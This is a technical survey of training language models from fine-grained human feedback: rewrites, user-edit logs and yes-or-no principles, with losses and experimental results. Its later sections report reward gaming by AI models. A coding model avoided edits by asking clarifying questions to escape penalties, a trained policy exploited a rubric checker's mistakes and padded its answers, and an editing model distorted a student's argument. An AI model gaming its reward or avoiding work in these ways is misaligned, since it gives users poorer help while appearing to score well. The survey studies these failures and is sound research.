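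The number of pairs seems to matter little, since the sample of 277 did almost as well as the full set. The size of the change doesn't explain the results either. First edits and the stepwise sample both changed one passage per pair, yet their scores were 95 points apart. First edits always fixed the earliest disliked passage, so they may have taught the model less about the rest of a response. Full rewrites, which fixed nearly five passages at once on average, did about as well as stepwise edits. Making deliberate changes that cover the whole response may matter more than limiting each pair to one change.

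### Why a small contrast should help

A preference label records which response won, and training has to spread the credit over every difference between the two responses. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the bloodstain example, when a pair differs only in "hot" and "cold", almost all the credit goes to that word.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the differences between a pair of responses into the behaviour people want, shallow biases such as a favourite word, and random variation in wording. Random variation doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but it makes training need more examples. Shallow biases are worse, because the model can learn them instead of the wanted behaviour. To remove both, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct only the factual errors in a model's descriptions of images. Training on 200 corrected descriptions reduced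 errors about as much as training on ten times as many ranked examples from another project, though the two datasets also differed in quality.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They took responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 32,000 prompts and had GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revise each one as little as possible. They called the resulting pairs contrastive revisions. For comparison, they had GPT-4-turbo write new responses to the same prompts. In both sets the chosen response came from the stronger model, but only the revisions stayed close to the rejected response.

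The researchers measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and reported the best of 18 checkpoints from each run. Training on the revisions raised accuracy by up to 7.65 percentage points. Training on the newly written responses lowered accuracy with all four preference losses. On a later version of the test, the best gains from preference losses were 5.95 and 2.25 points. The revisions were not very small. They averaged 1,108 single-character edits, compared with 1,607 for the new responses and 1,258 between two of Llama's own responses.

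Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure the useful share of the differences in a pair. Their score is

(σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where m is the chosen response's lead according to a reward model, e is the number of token edits between the responses, and p is the gap between their log-probabilities. If two pairs have the same lead, the one with fewer incidental differences scores higher. Across many training sets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement after training, compared with 0.43 for the lead alone.

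The differences within a pair need to be useful as well as small. When Huang and Goyal selected pairs by their full score, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 12.6% to 22.4%. When they ignored the reward model and selected the most similar pairs, the win rate reached only 14.8%, because this also removed the useful differences. Highlights help by showing the rewriter which differences to create.

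Huang and Goyal also examined what the models had learned by having GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs, and then between a model's answers before and after training. Differences that were common in the pairs were also common in the trained model's answers, whether or not they related to quality. In one dataset the chosen responses contained more emojis, and models trained on it also used more emojis.

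### How DPO can fail on near-identical pairs

If a rewrite changes "hot water" to "cold water" in a response that opens with "Great question!", the words before the change have the same context and therefore the same probabilities in both versions. They cancel in the DPO loss, so "Great question!" isn't pushed in either direction. The words after the change follow different contexts, so they don't cancel exactly. DPO makes "water" more likely after "cold" and less likely after "hot", even though nobody objected to "water".

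Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this gradient dilution in *TAB-PO*. They study models that extract information into structured records, where a correct and an incorrect record may differ in only one label. DPO spreads much of its update over punctuation and field names, and can make the correct label less likely if the model was unsure of it. To counter this, they add a supervised term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure of.

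The model also represents two near-identical versions in almost the same way, and Razin and colleagues showed that this similarity drives likelihood displacement. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives an extreme case in a toy model where a response's probability depends only on how often each word appears. In that model, DPO shifts probability towards sequences made entirely of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. For the corrected bloodstain pair, the result would be "cold cold cold". Real language models account for word order, but CH-Wang and colleagues still report that DPO on stepwise pairs sometimes caused "catastrophic degeneration".

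Ordinary DPO doesn't always fail on close pairs. Yu and colleagues also used it to train a model on their corrections, and the share of the model's responses containing errors fell from 74.7% to 57.5%. They set β to 0.5, while CH-Wang and colleagues used 0.1, and the higher value may have kept the policy closer to its starting point. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes Meta's account of Llama 3, whose developers avoided close pairs by discarding samples with similar responses before DPO.

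### Controlling the direction of training

CH-Wang and colleagues solved the problem with a loss from anchored preference optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed alongside their revisions. A preference pair doesn't show whether the chosen response is better than what the model already writes. If a model's answers usually score nine out of ten, and a pair contains an eight and a six, making the eight more likely could harm the model. APO lets the developer decide whether the chosen response should become more or less likely.

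Writing r₊ and r₋ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the two versions of the loss are

APO-zero: −σ(r₊) + σ(r₋)

APO-down: σ(r₊) − σ(r₊ − r₋)

APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. The table compares two possible results of training, each with a gap of 0.8 between the responses. A lower loss is better.

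| Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, −0.4 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| −2.0, −2.8 | 0.37 | −0.06 | −0.57 |

DPO doesn't distinguish between these results, while each APO loss clearly favours one. The APO terms also flatten out. The gradient of σ(r₊), for example, is largest when r₊ is 0, and falls to about 40% of that at 2 and 7% at 4. This limits how strongly training keeps adjusting a response whose probability has already changed a lot.

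D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down when they are worse. Their results fit this advice. In training on revisions by the stronger GPT-4-turbo, the best checkpoint gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and 0.55 with DPO, but lost 1.05 with APO-down. APO-down did best in training on existing pairs written mostly by weaker models.

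It is therefore surprising that CH-Wang and colleagues got their best validation results on rewrites with APO-down, which makes the improved version less likely. One possible reason is that their rewriter was no stronger than the model in training. Another is that most of the chosen versions in a chain still contained passages the annotator disliked. The model had already trained on the finished rewrites, so an unfinished one may have been a poor target. This second reason would explain the result for the stepwise pairs better than for the full rewrites, where APO-down also worked best.

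An earlier method avoids the problem by training only on the words that changed. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, called it FIGA. They had ChatGPT revise 17,333 weak responses by Alpaca-7B, using a better response as a guide, and then compared the two versions token by token. The loss is

−α Σ log p(added or substituted tokens in the revision) + β Σ log p(removed or replaced tokens in the original)

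with α set to 1 and β to 0.5. (This β is a weight on the removed tokens and has nothing to do with DPO's β.) Unchanged tokens have a weight of zero. In the bloodstain example, FIGA would raise the probability of "cold", lower that of "hot", and leave the greeting and the other steps out of the loss.

FIGA's results depend on which words it penalises. Guo and colleagues lowered the probability of a removed token only if the model had given it a probability above about 55%. This raised the average score on their tests from 31.7 to 34.9, compared with 32.7 for DPO. When they penalised every removed token, the score fell to 28.1, below the untrained model's. With no penalty it was 34.2, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the new words. Yu and colleagues used a milder weighting, in which corrected passages counted five times as much as unchanged ones. This lowered the share of responses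 with errors from 57.5% with ordinary DPO to 55.5%.

### What the rewrites leave out and what they add

Stepwise pairs make little use of the 145 liked passages. The rewriter received them, but they produced no pairs. If a liked passage stays the same, it appears in both versions, so the preference loss does not directly train the model to write more like it. The supervised fine-tuning beforehand reinforces liked passages, but no more than everything else in the final rewrite.

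The pairs also don't record how serious each fault was. An invented fact and a wordy sentence each produce one pair, with the same label. The annotators' reasons reach the model only through the rewriter's changes, and nobody checked whether those changes solved the problem. Nobody compared the two versions either, so the label "better" rests on the assumption that the procedure improves the response. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised response may even be worse than the original if its parts no longer fit together.

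The rewriting model can add its own habits to the text. The prompt allowed it to change text around a highlight and required it to correct formatting errors at every step. In one published example, about a review of a nacho restaurant, the original response said that the reviewer expected generous toppings. The rewrite expanded this into a general explanation of why toppings should be evenly spread, and ended with the reviewer's "broader expectation for attention to detail in nacho preparation". An annotator may have asked for more depth, but the model wrote that phrase. If many rewrites add generalities like this, training will reward them along with the corrections.

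*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) shows how consistent such habits can be. The study used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Three recent language models revised the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions changed it much more and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the argument by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also added that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

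CH-Wang and colleagues had the rewriter revise its own text, so the revisions may have added less new material. They measured only overall quality, which can't show whether the trained model also became more like the rewriter. A developer could check for this by looking for features that recur in the chosen versions but that no annotator requested. Users can also make the edits themselves, which removes the rewriting model but brings in their personal tastes.

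Another option is to train reward models on the highlights, so that no rewritten text enters training. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers to questions. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers. Annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained it. Wu and colleagues therefore dropped the exact boundaries and trained three reward models, one for relevance within each sentence, one for each sentence's accuracy, and one for the completeness of the whole answer.

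With these scores, reinforcement learning could penalise individual sentences instead of the whole answer. The resulting policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on ordinary preferences. In 200 overall comparisons, people preferred its answers 61 times and the other policy's 49 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores also had to balance each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance score, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy copied large amounts of text from its sources.

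## One log of user edits turned into three training signals

When a model drafts an email, a note or code, people often correct the draft before using it. A developer who stores both versions gets a correction in the user's own words, without paying annotators or asking a model to rewrite the text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one such log can supply three training signals: texts to imitate, preference pairs and costs. They compared the three signals in theory, then tested the first two, separately and combined, with simulated users.

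### Three objectives for the same record

Each record holds a context x, the model's draft y and the user's final version y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ equals y.

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the final version. It maximises the average of

log π(y′ | x)

The preference signal treats the final version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one, on the assumption that people edit to improve. Misra and colleagues use DPO, which maximises the average of

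log σ( β log [ π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )

The cost is the edit distance between the two versions, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A cost model f learns to predict this number from the context and the draft. Reinforcement learning then minimises the average, over the policy's own new responses, of

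f(x, y) + β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

This is the RLHF objective with a cost in place of a score. Since the cost model may be wrong about unfamiliar responses, the theory uses the highest cost consistent with the log. Computing this cost is impractical in general, and Misra and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

### What each signal keeps from one email

In an invented example, Tom asks a model to write an email asking Priya to move their budget meeting to Thursday, because the auditor isn't free until then. The model drafts: "Hi Priya. I hope this email finds you well. Could we move the budget meeting to Tuesday? The auditor can't attend before then. I've attached the agenda. Best, Tom." Tom deletes the second sentence, changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and sends the email. There is no agenda to attach, but he doesn't notice the sentence about it, so it stays in.

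The final email has 22 words, and Tom wrote only one of them. Imitation makes all 22 more likely, including the false sentence about the agenda. It discards the draft, so the model gets no direct signal that "Tuesday" was wrong or that Tom removed a greeting.

The preference pair does contain those changes. Training on it makes "Thursday" more likely relative to "Tuesday" and makes the greeting less likely. The agenda sentence is in both versions, so its effects mostly cancel. The pair records that the final version is better than the draft, but the final version may still be poor. The two versions are also nearly identical, and DPO can fail on such pairs, as CH-Wang and colleagues found with their rewrites.

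The edit cost is eight, seven of which come from the greeting. Misra and colleagues divide the cost by the length of the draft, here 29 words, which gives 0.28. If Tom had corrected only the day, the result would have been 0.03, and if he had deleted only the greeting, 0.24, so this measure treats a stale greeting as seven times as bad as the wrong day.

| Signal | Deleted greeting | Corrected day | Missed error about the agenda | A draft with no edits |
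|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Absent from the target | "Thursday" becomes more likely | Becomes more likely | The whole draft becomes more likely |
| Preference pair | Becomes less likely | "Thursday" gains on "Tuesday" | Mostly cancels | Cancels completely |
| Edit cost | Adds 7 edits | Adds 1 edit | Adds nothing | Cost of 0, the best possible |

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) describes a word-by-word conversion. It lowers the probability of words the user removed and raises the probability of words the user added. Unlike Guo and colleagues' FIGA, which gave no weight to words the user left alone, it reinforces those words, so this method too would train the model to produce the sentence about the agenda.

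### From edits to preferences

To justify using DPO on edits, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about users that they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and π\* is the ideal policy, which minimises the expected edit cost plus the KL penalty. If the ideal policy makes the Thursday email four times as likely as the Tuesday one, users must be four times as likely to change Tuesday to Thursday as to change Thursday to Tuesday.

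A record containing these two emails can arise in two ways. Either the model drafts y and the user changes it to y′, or the model drafts y′ and the user changes it to y. Leaving out x, the chance that y′ is the user's version is

π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) / [ π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) + π_ref(y′) q(y | y′) ]

If the model is equally likely to draft either email, the user's version is the Thursday one in 80% of such records. In general, the balance equation and the formula for the best policy reduce this expression to

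σ( [ c(y) − c(y′) ] / β )

where c is the expected edit cost. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower costs in place of higher scores. (The paper omits the division by β, which changes how strong the preference is but not its direction.) DPO's usual theory assumes that the model wrote both responses independently, and this derivation extends it to pairs in which a user wrote one by editing the other.

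The assumption may not hold because deleting a sentence usually takes less effort than writing one. Tom might remove an unwanted greeting but not add a missing one, and the difference in effort would then count as a preference for shorter emails. The definition of the ideal policy is also weak because it depends on what users change. If everyone overlooks the sentence about the agenda, the ideal policy could still include it.

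### When each signal should do best

Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal policy's most likely response. They prove that the edited texts are then at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution as the model's output is. Suppose the model's output starts at a distance of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The edited texts are at most 0.1 from the ideal if γ is 0.8, but could still be 0.45 away if γ is 0.1.

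Imitation trains the model to write like the edited texts, so the model can keep their remaining error however many records the developer collects. It should work best when users correct the drafts fully or when the model was already close. A developer can also repeat the process by deploying the trained model and collecting edits of its new drafts. Each round shrinks the distance again, and Misra and colleagues prove that the average excess cost approaches zero with enough rounds.

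DPO's bound doesn't contain γ, so a user who makes only small improvements can be as useful as a thorough one. The bound does depend on the balance equation and on coverage, which means the pairs must resemble responses the trained policy might write. The cost method needs neither γ nor the balance equation, and it should do best when a simple rule predicts the cost and the ideal policy is close to the reference model. All three bounds give a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than the minimum, so they can suggest which method to choose but can't settle the choice.

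### Tests with simulated users

The experiments used two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails based on them, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). The articles come from four domains. Each domain has a list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts without seeing the list, and Qwen 3 32B played the user and edited the drafts to match the list.

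A "strong" user applied every preference on the list, while a "weak" user applied a random selection each time. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each kind of user. They trained on data from one kind of user at a time, but always tested with the strong user, on 200 new requests.

They also tried two combinations. The early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the imitation and DPO objectives. The late ensemble keeps the imitation, DPO and early-ensemble models and chooses one for each request. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, but gives a boost to models it has used less often.

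The table shows the average edit cost per draft word, so lower is better. The last column gives the largest gap between each method and the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.736 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.577 |
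| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.870 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

(Some shortfalls don't match the averages shown, presumably because Misra and colleagues found the largest shortfall in each of three runs before averaging.)

The results for imitation fit the theory on summaries, where it helped a lot with the strong user's edits but hardly at all with the weak user's. On emails, the difference was small. DPO beat imitation on both tasks when the edits came from the weak user, but with the strong user's edits, summaries were worse after DPO than with no training. The models trained with DPO and the early ensemble tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off repetitive endings for every method before measuring the cost.

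Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because it has the smallest worst-case shortfall, but its lead over the early ensemble is far smaller than the variation between runs. It wasn't the best method in any setting. On emails with the strong user's edits, it did slightly worse than all three models it was choosing from. Trying out the weaker models uses up some of the 200 requests. The stronger result is that combining imitation with DPO reduced the editing that summaries needed by more than half compared with either method alone.

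The researchers then replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without retraining. Costs fell for every method in all four settings, and the pattern stayed much the same. The early ensemble was best in three settings and DPO in the fourth. The late ensemble again had the smallest worst-case shortfall (0.086, against 0.096 for the early ensemble). The new user had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so this does not test a change in what users want.

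### What real users leave unchanged

The simulated users always had a list to check the draft against, but real users may be busy or trusting. Some of the best evidence of what they miss comes from medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

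Each of those unedited replies would look like a perfect draft in the log. Imitation would reinforce the error, and the cost would be zero. DPO would not use the record, which is safest here but also discards drafts that people left alone because they were good.

Human checking still removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

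People also leave some of a model's style in the text they edit. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, and to write others unaided. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they remained closer to AI text than to that person's unaided writing, as measured by a style-comparison model. The participants felt that the edited drafts and their unaided writing represented them equally well. Training a model to imitate such edits would mostly teach it its own style, while training it to prefer the edited version over the original draft would at least move it towards the user's.

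Many drafts never reach the log of edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff in a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. An unused draft isn't necessarily bad, because the AI also wrote drafts for the many messages that got no reply.

### Why a long edit can matter less than a short one

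*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of 200 clinical notes with the final versions. The AI had written the drafts from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. One clinician changed two words to correct the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". Another added one word, changing "due to" to "likely due to", which made the diagnosis tentative. Others turned long paragraphs into bullet lists or moved a patient's history to another section. Edit distance has no operation for moving text, so it counts every word of a moved paragraph as deleted and then inserted.

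*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) collected both quality ratings and edit rates at the University of California, Davis. Ear, nose and throat specialists found no faults in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family doctors reported errors but changed a median of only 8.3%. The samples are small and the study didn't match ratings to edits, but heavy editing doesn't require a faulty draft. Average edit rates across all the physicians ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. A cost model trained on such a log without the editors' identities would confuse bad drafts with drafts edited by doctors who change a lot.

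Some edits have little to do with the quality of the draft. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also edit to follow billing rules, withstand legal scrutiny and match the norms of their specialty. Other edits add information. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Guo and colleagues note that most of these tools can't read the patient's chart. If a doctor adds a test result from the chart, training the model to imitate the edited note teaches it to write results that aren't in its input.

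A better edit distance may solve part of the problem. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) measures edits using text compression and tests the measure against the time four accounting experts spent editing 800 answers. But editing time reflects effort, so a distance that tracks it may still give little weight to an important correction that takes seconds, such as fixing a dose.

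### Training on edits in deployed products

Training a model to imitate user edits has worked in at least one large product. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud kept in their files. Their system waits until the programmer has finished editing the place where the model made its suggestion, then uses the code there as the training target. A second model shortens this code to the part the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove unsuitable examples. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance has the same weakness as an unedited draft, since a programmer can accept code without spotting a bug.

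At Cursor, which makes a code editor, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use acceptances and rejections directly for reinforcement learning. The company based part of the reward for its coding model, Composer, on the changes the model made to code. Cursor found that Composer learned to put off risky changes by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When Cursor noticed that the model was making changes less often, it altered the reward. An edit cost could create the same incentive in Tom's case, because a model that replies "Which day suits you?" gives him nothing to edit.

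## Written comments turned into yes-or-no principles

A written comment often explains why someone would change a draft, which an edit alone usually doesn't show. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a language model to turn comments into named criteria, or principles, each marked yes or no for whether the response satisfied it. They wanted rewards that cover any kind of request, as human preferences do, but are as easy to interpret as a check on the answer to a maths problem. They chose yes or no over a five-point scale because people disagree about what a three or a four means.

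### From a comment to a list of principles

The comments come from the team's own HelpSteer3 dataset. This version has 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. DeepSeek V3 read a comment and listed the principles its writer had applied to the response. For each principle, it had to quote a supporting passage and then mark whether the passage suggested that the response satisfied the principle (yes, no or partially). The prompt given to DeepSeek V3 contained no worked examples, because examples had strongly skewed the choice of principles in early tests.

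Without quotations, the model often produced principles that had no basis in the comment. The quotations let a string-matching program reject principles whose quotation poorly matched the comment, which removed 2.2% of them. Wang and colleagues also removed "helpfulness" (4.5%), which appeared mainly because of the fixed phrase that opens every comment. They then dropped every principle marked "partially" (13.8%), since a comment rarely shows whether "partially" means 10% or 90%.

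The last filter removed far more. An embedding model, which represents similar phrases as similar vectors, compared principles from different annotators, so "accuracy" could match "correctness". A principle stayed only if every other annotator of that response had raised a similar one. Of 1.2 million principles, about 100,000 remained, and merging the annotators' versions left roughly 33,000. These include 1,414 distinct principles, and more than half of the 33,000 are single words such as "clarity".

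### One comment through the filters

Suppose an annotator writes this about response A from the bloodstain example: "The response is partially helpful. It recommends hot water, which sets blood. It doesn't cover dried stains. The steps are fairly clear." The other two annotators also criticise the accuracy of the advice, but neither mentions dried stains.

| Extracted principle | Supporting quotation | Answer | Result |
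|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "partially helpful" | Partially | Removed as an overall judgment |
| Accuracy of information | "hot water, which sets blood" | No | Kept |
| Completeness | "doesn't cover dried stains" | No | Removed, because nobody else raised it |
| Clarity | "fairly clear" | Partially | Removed |

The remaining training example consists of the prompt, response A, the principle "accuracy of information" and the answer "no". A preference label would not have recorded that the objection was about accuracy. But the example doesn't show how serious the error is, and it leaves out the annotator's remark about hot water, so the reward model has to infer which part of the response is wrong.

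The last filter counts an annotator's silence on a point as disagreement. As with CH-Wang and colleagues' highlights, annotators may agree with complaints they didn't make. If only one annotator knows that hot water sets blood stains, and the others don't discuss accuracy, the filter removes the complaint. If the others praise the advice as accurate, the principles match but the answers conflict. Wang and colleagues don't describe a rule for this case.

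### A reward model that takes the principle as input

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a conversation, a response and a principle, and to answer "Yes" or "No". The reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A response with a 90% chance of "Yes" scores about 2.2, and one with a 99% chance scores about 4.6. The reward therefore measures the model's confidence that the response satisfies the principle, not how fully it does so. A developer can change the principle without retraining the model.

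A second version, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons in writing before it answers and takes more than 100 times as long as the first. The researchers compared both versions with reward models trained on ordinary preferences between responses to the same prompts.

The team used three tests. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly measure whether a reward model can identify the correct response. The team built the third, PrincipleBench, from 487 pairs of responses in which three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a stated principle and the other did not. Its principles also cover qualities such as clarity and avoiding repetition.

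| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, immediate answer | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary preferences, single score | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principles, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary preferences, with reasoning | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

The principle-based models won each comparison, but they had an advantage on the first two tests. The researchers chose a principle for each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for maths, while the ordinary models got no such hint. Their choice of "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions is hard to explain. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the immediate-answer model scored 81.9 on RM-Bench, where its lead over the ordinary model shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4, and 70.9 on JudgeBench, where its lead shrank from 7.4 to 2.0.

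Having many principles may also explain only part of the gain. A model trained on the single question of whether a response was helpful scored 79.9 and 71.4, also better than the ordinary model. With a smaller starting model of 8 billion parameters, the full set of principles led by only about one point on each test.

Strict filtering seemed to help, up to a point. When the researchers loosened the similarity threshold, they had 95,000 training examples instead of 33,000, but the JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 72.3. When they tightened it, they had 11,000 examples and the score was 73.7.

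On PrincipleBench, the ordinary model chose correctly in 89.5% of pairs without being given the principle, so its single score already reflected most of these qualities. Reasoning lowered the principle-based model's accuracy on this test. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded it.

### Training a policy on one principle at a time

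The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B as a policy. It wrote four responses to each prompt, and the reasoning reward model scored them on the one principle attached to that prompt. The policy was not given the principle. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, this training raised the policy's score from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the ordinary reward model raised it to 47.5. On WildBench, another set of real requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the reasoning reward model and was almost unchanged, at 67.4, with the ordinary one.

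This comparison can't show how much the principles contributed, because the principle-based reward model reasoned before scoring and the ordinary one did not. Wang and colleagues also reported Arena Hard scores without the usual correction for length and formatting, because the corrected scores changed depending on which other models' results were stored on the computer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the length or formatting of the responses.

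### Whether a named criterion is harder to exploit

A reward model that gives an overall score can reward any feature that happened to accompany good responses, such as length. Principles should make this less likely, because the model has to answer a specific question. The best evidence in *RLBFF* comes from RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style. The immediate-answer model chose correctly in 80.5% of these pairs and the ordinary model in 64.2%. On the easy pairs, where style favours the better response, the ordinary model did better (89.2% against 85.5%).

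Resisting style in a fixed test is easier than resisting a policy that is being trained to raise its score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied such training with rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. The rubrics came from a machine-generated collection, so the study tests named criteria but not how criteria are extracted from comments. A language model checked each criterion during training, and three stronger models later checked its verdicts.

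When GPT-4o-mini checked responses to medical questions, the policy learned to exploit its mistakes. At first, three stronger models all rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion. RLBFF removes partial cases from its training data, so its reward model has no training examples of them.

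Accurate checking didn't solve the problem either. After medical training with the better checker, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and adding material is an easy way to meet them. Principles such as "relevance" could discourage padding, but RLBFF applies only one principle to each prompt. If that principle is "completeness", the reward has no separate penalty for excessive length.

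### Choosing and weighting the principles

Someone also has to decide which criteria matter and how much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a weakness of the usual method, a weighted sum. A response can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3, and clarity, completeness and politeness have a weight of 1 each. A clear, complete and polite answer that wrongly recommends hot water scores 3 out of 6, the same as an accurate answer that fails the other three criteria. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them.

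RLBFF doesn't explicitly weight its principles, so their relative influence depends on the annotators' habits. A principle that survives the filters more often applies to more prompts and so influences the policy more. The most common words in the principles are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". Several people are likely to mention these qualities independently, but that doesn't necessarily make them the most important.

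General criteria may also be too vague for specialised work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested whether rubrics could predict which of two research reports people preferred. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance, while rubrics generated for each question did much better.

Even detailed criteria can miss what experts notice. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had varied the prompts to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers' choices between pairs of documents had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect. Scoring with expert-written rubrics took more than twice as long, and the correlation was only 0.15. The gap was smaller on a measure based on individual judgments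 (66.9% for paired choices against 54.2% for rubrics). These results depend on the prompts having produced the intended differences in quality, but they are still a reason to keep the overall preference alongside any principles.

### When the extracting model misreads the comment

The quotation check confirms only that a passage appears in the comment, so it misses cases where the passage doesn't support the principle. For example, "hot water, which sets blood" would pass as evidence of poor clarity. To measure such errors, Wang and colleagues asked three volunteers to compare 126 extracted principles with the original comments. The majority judged 88.9% of them faithful and the other 14 unfaithful. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45), so even people found some comments hard to interpret.

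In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) generate a rubric from experts' comments on particular passages, use it to predict what the experts would write about new passages, and revise it where the predictions fail. Across nine tasks, the average score for matching unseen comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with one. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a language model had written the documents and the comments followed a known rubric. On the two tasks with naturally collected comments, the scores rose by 0.42 and 0.73 points.

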